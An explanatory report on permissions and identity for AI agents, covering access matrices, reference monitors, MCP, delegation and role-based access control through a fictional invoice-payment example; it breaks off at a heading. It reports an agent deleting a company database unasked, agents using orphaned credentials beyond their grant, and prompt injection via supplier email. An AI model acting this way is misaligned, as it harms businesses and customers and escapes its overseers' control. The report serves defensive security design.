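# Permissions for AI agents and people in shared systems: how they are represented, enforced and reviewed

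## What is a permission in a shared computer system?

A permission is a statement that an actor may perform an operation on a resource, possibly under conditions. For example, a payroll clerk may read salary records, and a backup program may copy a database, but only at night. Security writers also call permissions "privileges" or "rights", a usage unrelated to whether AI systems have moral or legal rights.

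A shared computer system needs permissions when its users should not all be able to do the same things. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out a vocabulary that researchers still use. It includes the word "principal" for an actor to which a system can grant permissions, and which is therefore "the unit of accountability". Their opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, uses an airline as an example. A reservations clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might want to withhold that list from reservations clerks so that a police request for it goes to a suitably senior manager.

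For decades, the principals in shared computer systems were people and the programs working for them. Now they also include AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that is connected to tools, such as email or a payment service, and chooses for itself which tool calls to make to pursue a goal.

The rest of this report uses one fictional example. Dana works in accounts payable and asks an AI agent to pay invoice 731, for $480, to Northfield Supplies and mail the supplier the receipt. Dana's role, meaning the set of permissions that comes with the job, allows much more than this task needs. It covers paying any approved invoice up to $10,000, reading all supplier files and sending company mail.

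### Authentication and authorization

When the payment request arrives, the payment service has to establish who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender may make it (authorization). The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards institute NIST, strictly separates the two. It also allows for requests from a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, provided that it acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to do so.

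*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) illustrates what authentication contributes with a toy system whose running programs can only send each other messages. The system stamps every message with the sender's number, which the sender cannot alter. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender's number doesn't have to be secret, because knowing it does not help anyone forge the stamp. Authorization is the separate matter of what the recipient then does for program 6389.

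The gap between the two widens with agents. An agent may hold a valid token, a digital credential that it presents with each request, and still lack the authority for a particular request, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The payment service could verify that a request came from Dana's agent but have no evidence that Dana wanted this payment.

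### The access matrix

Lampson's paper also contains the standard picture of permissions, the access matrix. It has a row for each actor (Lampson's "domain", later writers' "subject"), a column for each thing that needs protection (an "object"), and in each cell the set of operations which that actor may perform on that object. For Dana's company a corner of it might look like this:

| | Invoice 731 | Northfield file | Other supplier files | Company mail |
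|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, pay | read | read | send |
| Colleague who keeps the supplier files | read, approve | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | send |
| Backup program | read | read | read | read |
| Dana's AI agent | read, pay | read | none | send |

The backup program may read everything but not change it. An administrator could have given the agent different permissions, for example by copying Dana's row to save time.

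Cells can hold business operations as well as "read" and "write". In *Access Control*, Sandhu and Samarati (1994) gave the example of a bank account with the operations inquiry, credit and debit. A debit reads and writes the balance, but the user can't do either directly. An application program does both, following the rules for a debit. "Pay" works the same way in Dana's table.

Dana's real permission, however, is a rule that covers any approved invoice up to $10,000, and a matrix represents it poorly. The matrix would need a column for every invoice and an update to Dana's row each time a colleague approves one.

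A full matrix would also be enormous and mostly empty, so real systems store it in pieces. Storing it by column gives each object an access control list, which records who may do what to that object. Storing it by row gives each actor a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants permission to use it, so a service that receives one does not need to look up the holder.

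The choice between access control lists and capabilities matters most when somebody has to answer a question about permissions. With access control lists, as Sandhu and Samarati explain, it is easy to see who can access invoice 731, and easy to revoke everyone's access by emptying its list. Finding everything that one actor can do, however, means checking the list of every object in the system. With capabilities, it is easy to see everything an actor can do, but finding everyone who can access invoice 731 means checking every actor's tokens. Capabilities therefore suit an investigator who suspects an agent and needs its row of the access matrix, while access control lists suit an auditor who is looking into a payment and needs the invoice's column.

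Operating systems mostly adopted access lists, and the early computers built around capabilities did not sell. Combinations of the two are common, though. Lampson described one that is still familiar, in which a program asks to open a file, the system checks the file's list once, and the program gets a capability that it uses for all later reads.

### Granting, forbidding and requiring

Lampson's matrix uses extra marks to separate being able to use something from being able to let others use it. An actor with "owner" in a cell may add any permission for that object to anybody's row. A "copy flag" on a permission lets its holder pass on that permission only. An actor with "control" over another actor may remove permissions from that actor's row. Lampson argued that without the copy flag, nobody could stop a subordinate program that still had bugs from giving out access indiscriminately. The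 same concern applies to an agent that can recruit other agents. Dana's agent can read the Northfield file but cannot pass that permission to a helper, because its "read" permission has no copy flag.

Even this does not stop the agent from reading the file and sending the contents to the helper. Sandhu and Samarati note that controls of this type, which they call discretionary, do not restrict what a user does with information after receiving it.

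Some objects should have no owner in this sense. For example, a customer who opens a bank account does not decide which bank employees can see it. The power to grant access also has layers. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that to find out whether a person could ever get at a file, one must ask whether the person has access now, whether the person can change who has access, whether the person can change who may make that change, and so on.

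A prohibition differs from a missing permission. In most systems, the agent's empty cell under "other supplier files" already means refusal, but a later grant can fill it. An explicit denial would still block access after that grant if the system gives denials priority. Sandhu and Samarati call a system "closed" if it refuses whatever nobody has allowed and "open" if it allows whatever nobody has forbidden. They caution that mixing permissions with denials can become extremely complicated.

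Duties are the least developed of these. They are separate from permissions, so permission to pay does not by itself oblige Dana to pay. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. An example would be having to state a reason before opening a supplier's bank details. Newer systems can also attach an "obligation" to an approval, such as filing the receipt after paying, but this does not by itself guarantee that anyone files it.

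### The classical principles and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection, and three of them come up constantly in arguments about agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also makes review easier, because when someone has misused a privilege, fewer programs held it and investigators have fewer to examine.

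Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in between. Systems that check permission only when a file is opened have this problem. If the owner withdraws access while someone is using the file, letting them finish may expose something sensitive, but cutting them off at once may ruin their work. The problem is more likely to arise when an agent works unattended for hours on one approval, because there is more time for the permission to change.

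A system with fail-safe defaults refuses any access that its rules don't explicitly allow. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. A fault in such a system tends to deny someone access they should have, and that person complains. If a system instead allows everything its rules don't forbid, a fault tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard any of their principles as absolute, but they treated a violation as a warning that a design needed a second look.

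A shared system needs a mechanism to check permissions. The classic account of one is Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel advising the US Air Force. The panel was concerned about malicious users with legitimate accounts, because physical security around a computer centre does not stop them. It proposed the reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with what the user running the program is allowed to do. The panel required the monitor to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

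These three requirements were hard to meet. Anderson's report applied them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, which ran most of its own code with memory checks suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A current US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, has the same three requirements, but it is not included in the low, moderate or high standard set of controls.

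Modern systems usually split the monitor's work in two. A decision point decides whether a request complies with the rules, and an enforcement point blocks the request or lets it through. Several applications can then share one set of rules. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for the messages between the two points, became final in January 2026. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, if useful, context such as the time. For Dana's task, these could be the agent, "pay" with the amount $480, invoice 731, and 10:42 on a Tuesday. The decision point returns true or false. An error in evaluating a request counts as false, which again follows the fail-safe default.

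The answer can also carry obligations. Each implementation defines what they mean, and an enforcement point that cannot interpret them "may" reject the request but need not. So a company that requires a receipt to be filed after each payment has to make sure that both ends can interpret that obligation. The request also allows only one subject, so if the agent is the subject, somebody has to decide where to put Dana's identity.

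### How an AI agent makes a request

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a program, called the host, to turn some of that text into action. Surapani and colleagues describe the steps, and Dana's payment would go through them roughly as follows.

The host gives the model Dana's instruction and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the inputs the tool takes. The model responds with structured text containing the tool name "pay_invoice" and the inputs 731 and $480. No money has moved yet. The host reads this text, adds a credential and sends a request to the payment service, which carries it out. The service returns a result, such as a receipt number, and the host adds it to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next call, perhaps to look up Northfield's address, and after that one to send the mail.

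Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A service offers its tools through an MCP server, and any host that follows the protocol can find and call them in a common format.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread fast, but its security has lagged behind. The project's announcement of its current version reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads are a loose measure of use. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2026 measurement in which about 41% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools without any authentication. This does little harm if a server offers only public information, as some of those may. But without authentication, a server that pays invoices could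 not check whether a request was permitted, because it would not know whose permissions to look up.

Since its July 2026 version, MCP has required every request sent over the web to name the tool in its header, the outer part of the message, so that a gateway along the way can permit or refuse the call without opening the body. In the announcement's sample request, which searches for otters, the header contains the tool's name, "search", and the body contains "otters". For Dana's task, a gateway that reads only headers could detect that the agent is trying to pay an invoice, but not which invoice or how much. To enforce a limit of $480, some component must also read the inputs in the body.

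### The assumption that agents disturb

A traditional program for paying invoices follows steps its programmer wrote in advance. It reads the invoice, checks the approval, pays, and mails the receipt, so a reviewer can list every permission it will ever use by reading the code. Dana's agent has no such list because it chooses its steps as it works, partly based on what it has just read. It might take Northfield's address from the supplier file, search old mail for it, or send the receipt to an outside service for conversion to another format.

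Wei and Xiong consider this the break with all earlier models of access control. They argue that those models were designed for requests from code whose behaviour was "specified, not sampled". A language model's output is sampled from a range of likely continuations, so the same instruction can lead to different calls on different days. In their example, there are two plans for producing the same report. One is to draft it from approved records on the company's own machines, and the other is to send the records to a hosted analysis service. An administrator could satisfy least privilege by granting exactly the permissions the second plan needs, even though the first plan would produce the report without disclosing the records.

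This seems right about least privilege but too sweeping about sixty years of work. Anderson's panel had already assumed that users would run arbitrary programs, including hostile ones. A reference monitor can hold an agent to its permissions, as it does any other program, whatever the agent requests. The harder task is deciding which permissions the job requires before the agent has settled how to do it. If Dana's agent has too few, it may pay the invoice and then be unable to send the receipt. If it has all of Dana's permissions, it could pay the wrong supplier and still pass every check, provided that supplier has an approved invoice for no more than $10,000.

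## Does an AI agent act as its user, as a program or as itself?

When Dana's agent sends a payment request, the payment service has to attach it to a principal before it can look up any permissions. The agent can use Dana's login, run under an account shared with other programs, have its own identity, or appear as a pair, "this agent acting for Dana". Invoice 731 is paid in all four cases, so the company may not notice which one it has chosen until something goes wrong. Suppose the security team discovers at 11:00 that the agent has been following instructions hidden in a supplier's email. The team wants to stop the agent at once, but Dana has forty more invoices to pay that day.

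| The agent's identity | What the payment service receives | What the log shows | How to stop the agent but not Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana's password, session or key | Dana paid invoice 731 | Change Dana's password and keys, end every open session, sign Dana in again |
| Shared service account | The account's key | "ap-automation" paid invoice 731 | Disable the account and every program that uses it, or give all the other programs a new key |
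| Its own identity | A credential for this agent | "ap-agent" paid invoice 731 | Disable "ap-agent" |
| A pair | Evidence of both identities | "ap-agent", acting for Dana, paid invoice 731 | Disable "ap-agent", or only its authority to act for Dana |

Organisations tend to fit agents into the types of identity they already use. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, lists the usual choices as human users, shared service accounts and "stateless workloads", meaning programs that keep no memory between requests. Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software, and so has an interest in concluding that agents need something better. But NIST, which does not sell identity software, describes much the same practices.

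### Borrowing Dana's login

Dana can lend the agent a login by typing a password into the agent, or by creating a key under the same account and pasting it into the agent's settings. Dana could also install the agent on a work laptop, where it runs with whatever access Dana has after signing in. In each case, the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from Dana.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. The post's main objection is that this destroys accountability. The loss matters most in systems that need non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that people cannot plausibly deny what they did. The post gives payments and health records as examples. If an agent uses Dana's credentials, the log names Dana as the payer of invoice 731 whichever of them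 paid it. Dana could therefore deny having made the payment, or be blamed for one the agent made.

Stopping the agent is hard too. Changing the password shuts it out only if the payment service also ends the sessions opened with the old one, and any keys made under Dana's account may keep working. The security team still couldn't tell which of the morning's payments the agent made without asking Dana or checking the agent software's own records, if it kept any.

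An agent installed on a laptop raises a further problem, because the company may not know it exists. NIST notes that local agents make it hard to keep a central register of agents and encourage people to store permanent credentials in local files. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that local agents will persist, since many developers prefer to work that way, and recommend running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach. A sandbox would contain some of the damage, but the payment log would still show Dana's name if the agent still signs in as Dana.

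Private customers are the most likely to keep lending their logins to agents. A company can require its employees to register their agents, but an online shop has little control over which agents its customers use, and may not be able to tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. According to the post, the secure method will also have to be the easy one. That seems right, since typing a password takes Dana ten seconds and works on almost every site.

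### Running under a shared service account

A service account is an account for a program. Dana's company might have one called "ap-automation", which a program uses to pay recurring bills at night and to send payment reminders. Connecting the agent to it takes little work because the account already exists and has the necessary permissions. The agent doesn't get Dana's login, and the team can stop the agent without changing Dana's access.

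However, it cannot stop the agent without affecting the other programs. Disabling "ap-automation" also stops the nightly bills and the reminders. The alternative is to issue a new key to every program except the agent, which requires finding every program that uses the old one. The log shows that some program with the key paid invoice 731, but not which program, and it does not mention Dana.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a fictional case in which a team under deadline pressure connects a purchasing agent to an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent reads email, checks suppliers' terms and places orders unattended. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. The investigators have chat transcripts,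 fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these is enough on its own to show clearly what happened, and no named person is answerable for the agent. The case shows how these weaknesses could combine, but because it is fictional, it is not evidence of how often they do.

Service accounts also tend to rely on long-lived keys. A typical key is a bearer credential, which means the payment service accepts it from whoever presents it. NIST points out that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Anyone who copies one can use it until someone cancels it. One existing remedy is to issue credentials that expire quickly. Another is to make the sender prove possession of a separate secret key along with the token, so that a stolen token is useless alone. NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from exposure to attackers.

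Stray keys are more dangerous around agents than around ordinary programs. A traditional payment program uses the key in its settings and never looks for another. If an agent's first attempt fails, it may look for another way to do the task, and according to NIST it may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access than anyone gave it.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the company had given it a routine task. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Rental businesses that used PocketOS temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said three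 months of reservations were gone. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply. The agent wrote that it had deleted a storage volume to try to fix a "credential mismatch", although "you never asked me to delete anything". It also listed safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions without explicit permission. The reply is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked for its reasons writes a plausible account afterwards. But it does suggest that the rule was only an instruction to the model, and that no enforcement point could have blocked the command.

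The deletion went through, so the agent presumably had access to a credential that allowed it. Mallett does not report whose credential it was or whether anyone meant the agent to have it, and the diagnosis depends on both. If the agent used a developer's own login, the log would show the developer deleting the database. If it used a key it had found in a file, this would be a case of the orphaned credentials NIST warns about, and the company's mistake would have been to leave the key there with permission to delete. If the credential had been issued to the agent itself, an administrator would have granted it far too much access. The agent's separate identity would not have prevented the deletion in that case, but it would have shown immediately who had done it.

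### An identity of its own, with a sponsor

NIST wants companies to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions. In Dana's company, the agent would become "ap-agent", with its own row in the access matrix. The security team could then disable "ap-agent" at 11:00 without stopping Dana from paying invoices.

Software cannot keep a password secret the way a person can, so the platform that runs an agent usually confirms the agent's identity to other services. In SPIFFE, an open standard for the identities of running programs, the platform checks which program is running and where, then issues a credential with the program's name. The program presents this credential to other services. The credential expires soon and the platform replaces it, so nobody needs to store a permanent key in a file.

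Amazon's cloud business, AWS, previewed a feature of this kind in December 2026. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes how it works. The service compares a running program's environment with an identity template and, if they match, issues a short-lived credential. It works for agents on AWS's agent platform and for programs on its Kubernetes service, which runs software in containers. The credential is either a signed token, which lasts at most an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours by default. Administrators can shorten the certificate's lifetime to as little as one hour. The resource name includes the organisation's identifier, which helps auditors trace a credential to its owner.

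These lifetimes also affect how quickly the company can revoke an agent's access. If the payment service checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired, "ap-agent" could keep making payments for up to an hour after the security team stops issuing new tokens to it. To stop it sooner, the payment service would have to check on every request whether the identity is still active, as complete mediation requires.

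Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, puts agents in the same directory as a company's employees. Administrators create each agent identity from a "blueprint", a template for one kind of agent, and can stop every agent made from a blueprint by disabling it. Some systems accept only accounts that look like a person's, such as those with a mailbox. For these systems, the product can pair an agent with a special user account. It also distinguishes an agent's owner, who manages it technically, from its sponsor.

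A sponsor is the named person or unit answerable for an agent. The agent cannot be its own sponsor, because nobody can discipline it, sue it or make it repay $480. Dana is not an obvious choice either, because Dana asked for one payment but did not choose the model, connect it to the payment service or decide what it may do. The sponsor of "ap-agent" might be the head of accounts payable, who would have to decide whether the company still needs it and would take the call at 11:00. If that person leaves, the company has to appoint a replacement, or nobody will feel able to switch the agent off.

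### Wikipedia's bots

English-language Wikipedia has handled automated accounts in a similar way for about twenty years. Volunteers write programs, called bots, that fix links, update templates or undo vandalism. A bot must have an account separate from its operator's, normally with a name that identifies it as a bot. The operator describes the task in a public request, and a group of experienced editors reviews it, usually after a trial with a limited number of edits. An approved bot receives a status called the bot flag, which, among other things, lets other editors hide its edits from the list of recent changes.

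The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits and has to answer complaints about them. If a bot malfunctions, an administrator can block its account, and the operator can still edit and discuss the fault. Wikipedia treats "assisted editing" differently. An editor who uses a tool to suggest changes but decides on each one can normally make them from their own account. The dividing line is roughly whether a person makes each decision, and a company could use the same line for agents. If the agent only fills in the payment form and Dana checks it and presses the button, the log can reasonably show Dana.

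The precedent also includes software that makes uncertain judgements. Since 2010, ClueBot NG has used machine learning to decide which Wikipedia edits look like vandalism, and it reverts them without asking anyone. But it has one narrow task, and reviewers could test it on that task before approving it. Approval by task is much less suited to an agent that both pays invoices and answers suppliers' questions. Wikipedia also works in public, and editors can undo most bad edits in seconds, while a company that has paid the wrong supplier has to ask for the money back.

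### This agent, acting for Dana

A separate identity for the agent does not identify Dana as the user. If the payment service checks only the permissions of "ap-agent", a colleague who is allowed to read invoices but not pay them could ask the agent to pay one, and the service would allow the payment. The log would not show who had asked.

The fourth representation includes both identities and lets the payment service check both. Suppose the company has limited "ap-agent" to $1,000, while Dana's own limit is $10,000. The agent could pay invoice 731 when acting for Dana, but not an invoice for $3,000, although Dana could pay that one personally. It could not pay anything when acting for the colleague. The security team can also disable the agent entirely, or withdraw only its authority to act for Dana while it continues to work for others.

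All this depends on reliable evidence that the agent is acting for Dana, which a signed delegation token can supply. If the agent can write Dana's name into the request itself, the pair shows only that the agent claims to act for Dana.

Surapani and colleagues argue that even two names are too few, and arrange the principals behind an agent's request in five layers.

| Layer | Principal | In Dana's task |
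|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Dana |
| 1 | Operator or deployer | Dana's employer, which chose the model and tools and set the policies |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | The agent that plans the payment |
| 3 | Sub-agents | A helper that the agent starts to find Northfield's address |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The payment service, the supplier files and the mail system |

The layers are ordered by authority. Every action in a lower layer should trace back to a person in layer 0 and stay within what that person delegated, and that person should be able to contest the result. Layer 1 also imposes limits. The employer may prohibit a payment that Dana requests, and it may have connected the agent to tools that Dana has no permission to use. Real systems can be more complicated than the table because agents can delegate to others at the same level and several chains of delegation can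 merge.

Surapani and colleagues count as a principal anything whose identity, authority, obligations or accountability matters to a tool call, which includes tool endpoints as well as Dana. They also include endpoints because an endpoint can be a source of trouble as well as a target. For example, Dana's agent needs permission to read the company's mail, and the mail may contain a stranger's instructions. The researchers therefore track the path of authority separately from the path of information. A message from Northfield may reach the agent and influence what it does, but Northfield has no authority to order a payment.

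Saltzer and Schroeder treated a principal as the unit of accountability, but under this scheme's wide definition, only layers 0 and 1 contain anyone who can be held to account. A log that names all five layers can show where an action came from, though the company still has to know which person in layer 1 is the sponsor.

Layer 0 can also contain no one, or several people. An agent that looks for overdue invoices every night acts without a request from Dana or anyone else, so its authority has to come from the company, and the sponsor is the nearest thing to a user. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from five people with different permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats agents that act for several users as a separate use case. A service that receives a request from "this agent acting for the accounts team" has to decide whether to apply only the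 permissions that all five share or those of the person who gave the last instruction. Applying only the shared permissions is safer but may leave the agent unable to do much.

### What counts as one agent?

NIST had raised many of these issues as open questions in February. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It also asked how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to bind an agent's identity to that of the person it acts for. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post was based partly on those responses.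 In October, the same writers and two colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) as a follow-up.

The planned project would start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a stranger's agent using an online shop, for possible later work.

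It is hard to decide whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary, because "Dana's agent" can mean the product, the company's configured copy of it, or the single run that began when Dana asked for invoice 731 to be paid. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed this ambiguity in OAuth at a November meeting. OAuth is the most common standard for giving software limited access to an account, and it has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The distinction matters more with sub-agents, because a service may receive a request from one that did not exist a minute earlier.

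The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent, on the grounds that accounts designed for people suit short-lived agents badly. If a company's 200 employees each start 20 tasks a day, and each task uses one agent and three helpers, the company creates 16,000 identities daily. Software can easily issue that many, but no sponsor can review them one at a time. Credentials can also outlast their agents, since a certificate with AWS's default lifetime is still valid for almost 12 hours after an agent finishes a two-minute task.

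A workable compromise uses two levels. The company registers "ap-agent" once, with a sponsor and a maximum set of permissions, and each run receives a temporary identifier beneath it. The sponsor reviews one entry, but an investigator can still find the run that paid invoice 731, and the security team can stop that run or every copy. Microsoft's blueprints have roughly this structure. The company also has to remove the identity everywhere it appears, including in the mail system. Booth and colleagues list SCIM for this purpose, which is a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across several systems.

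### The cost to users' privacy

Identifiers that help an investigator follow an agent from one service to another can also help anyone else follow the person behind it. Flanagan compares this with tracking people across websites, but expects agents to reveal more. Visits to several airline sites show only that someone may want to fly. The instructions to an agent might show that the traveller has a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview to keep secret from their employer. No company in that transaction needs all of these details, but a shared identifier could let someone combine them.

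Dana has less privacy to lose when paying the company's bills, since the employer is entitled to know who paid invoice 731. Even so, Northfield only needs to know that the money came from a customer and which invoice it settles, so it does not need Dana's name. Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without necessarily learning who gave that authority. The company could keep the full record of Dana, the agent and the run, and send outsiders only a statement that it had authorised the payment.

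An agent acting for a consumer could show a different identifier to each service, so that an airline and a pharmacy could not match their records. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in, already allows this for people. But if an agent misbehaved at both the airline and the pharmacy, neither could tell that it was the same agent without help from whoever issued the identifiers. That limitation seems acceptable for ordinary shopping, provided that the issuer keeps the records and somebody has the power to demand them. A service may not need to identify an agent that is only reading a public web page.

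## Why is a role too coarse for an AI agent?

After the payment service identifies a request as coming from "ap-agent" acting for Dana, it must then check what the agent may do. Many companies would use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators give permissions to roles and then assign people or programs to those roles. If an administrator put "ap-agent" in Dana's accounts-payable role, the agent could pay invoice 731 and mail the receipt, but the payment service would also allow it to do many things that Dana never asked for.

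### How role-based access control works

Roles first appeared in shared computer systems in the 1970s, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) described them formally in *Role-Based Access Controls*. At the time, the US government's security criteria, which came out of military research, offered two kinds of control. One used labels for classified information, and the other let users share whatever they controlled. Most people assumed the second kind suited businesses, but Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed roles instead because employees usually don't own the information they work with. A hospital doctor may prescribe medicine, for example, but should not be able to pass that power to a nurse. In the paper's model, the organisation attaches permissions to job functions, and users cannot pass them on.

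In this model of role-based access control, permissions cover "transactions", each of which is a procedure together with the data it uses. Permissions on transactions can separate the job of a bank teller who enters a deposit from that of a supervisor who corrects one, whereas file permissions cannot, because both people need the same read and write access to the same files. A user can run a transaction only if they have an active role, they are authorised to take on that role, and the role includes the transaction.

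Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave a more general definition. Its basic version has these components:

| Component | Notation | In Dana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | U | Dana and 199 colleagues |
| Roles | R | Accounts-payable clerk, purchasing manager |
| Permissions | P | Pay any approved invoice up to $10,000, read supplier files, send company mail |
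| Sessions | S | Dana's login on Tuesday morning |
| User assignment | UA ⊆ U × R | Dana is an accounts-payable clerk |
| Permission assignment | PA ⊆ P × R | An accounts-payable clerk may send company mail |

UA is a list of user-role pairs, and PA is a list of permission-role pairs. A user can have many roles and a role can have many users. The same goes for roles and permissions.

Each session *s* belongs to one user for as long as it lasts. That user activates some or all of their assigned roles, and the set of active roles is roles(*s*). The session then has every permission that belongs to at least one active role:

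permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some *r* in roles(*s*) }

The fuller versions add a hierarchy and constraints. In a hierarchy, senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, so an accounts-payable manager can do whatever a clerk can. Constraints limit who can hold which roles. A company might forbid anyone from being both purchasing manager and accounts-payable manager, since that person could order goods from a fake supplier and pay for them. It might also limit a role to one member, or require people to hold one role before they can get another.

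RBAC saves administrators a lot of work. If 40 clerks need the same 50 permissions, assigning them directly takes 40 × 50 = 2,000 entries. With a role it takes 40 + 50 = 90. When a clerk leaves, the administrator removes one entry instead of 50. For organisations with high staff turnover, Ferraiolo and Kuhn called roles "the only logical choice". Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found that a role's permissions tend to change more slowly than its members. The people who assign staff to roles therefore need less technical skill than the people who design the roles.

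Roles also help with reviews. In the Unix operating system, you can easily list the members of a user group, but finding out what the group can do generally means searching the whole file system. Sandhu and colleagues wanted a role's members and its permissions to be about equally easy to find. In 2004 a US standards committee adopted role-based access control (RBAC) as an industry standard, according to NIST.

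### Giving the agent Dana's role

An agent can have a role under this definition, and the problems arise after it has one. Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human only "for simplicity", and noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents such as robots. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026), however, lists human principals among the assumptions of classical access control that fail for AI agents.

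Dana wants one payment of $480 and one email. The accounts-payable role leaves out at least six facts about that task, and each omission allows a harmful request.

| Missing fact | What Dana wanted | A harmful request | Why the role permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For whom the agent acts | Dana | A colleague who may not pay invoices asks the agent to pay one | "ap-agent" has the role whoever asks |
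| Which task | Pay and send a receipt | The agent reads every supplier's file | The role covers all supplier files |
| Which invoice and recipient | Invoice 731, Northfield | The agent pays invoice 713, for $9,200, to another supplier | Invoice 713 is approved and under $10,000 |
| How many times | Once | The agent gets no reply and mails the receipt fifty times | Each email is permitted |
| Until when | This morning | A run that nobody stopped pays another invoice next week | The role assignment has no end date |
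| Who prompted the request | Dana | Text in a supplier's email leads the agent to send out other suppliers' prices | The role covers company mail |

All six pass because the role check compares only the permission that a request needs with the permissions in the session. Two requests that need the same permission therefore get the same answer in the same session. Paying invoice 731 and paying invoice 713 both need "pay any approved invoice up to $10,000", so the check cannot allow one and refuse the other.

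Other parts of the system may catch some of these mistakes. The payment service probably blocks a second payment on the same invoice, but that is a bookkeeping rule and would apply without any roles. The mail system probably has no similar rule against sending a receipt twice.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn described a version of this problem for human users. A company may want to let the same employee both initiate and authorise payments, as long as nobody authorises a payment they initiated. They pointed out that the system cannot check this from roles alone, because it also has to know who the user is. It must compare that user with the person who initiated the payment, and a role doesn't record who that was.

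With agents, nearly every important restriction is of this kind. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check whose authority an agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, at which service and within what limits. A role check covers at most part of this. Wei and Xiong describe how the rest is lost between the instruction and the check. An instruction to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail. The mail system then checks only that the credential is valid, so every check succeeds without confirming that the message contains the summary or is going to Alice.

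The last row of the table is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction and follows it. The agent in that row has permission to read the supplier's email and to send mail, and it needs both for its job. The mail system receives the same kind of request whether it originated with Dana or the supplier.

Agents can also undermine RBAC's constraints. Suppose the company forbids accounts-payable clerks from approving invoices. If the system counts "ap-agent" as a separate user, an administrator could give it the approver role without breaking that rule, and Dana could then have the agent approve invoices. Sandhu and colleagues warned that these constraints fail if one person has two user identifiers, and an agent that follows Dana's instructions is close to a second identifier for Dana. The company could fix this by applying the constraint to Dana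 and the agent together, but the system would then have to record whom the agent acts for.

### Role explosion

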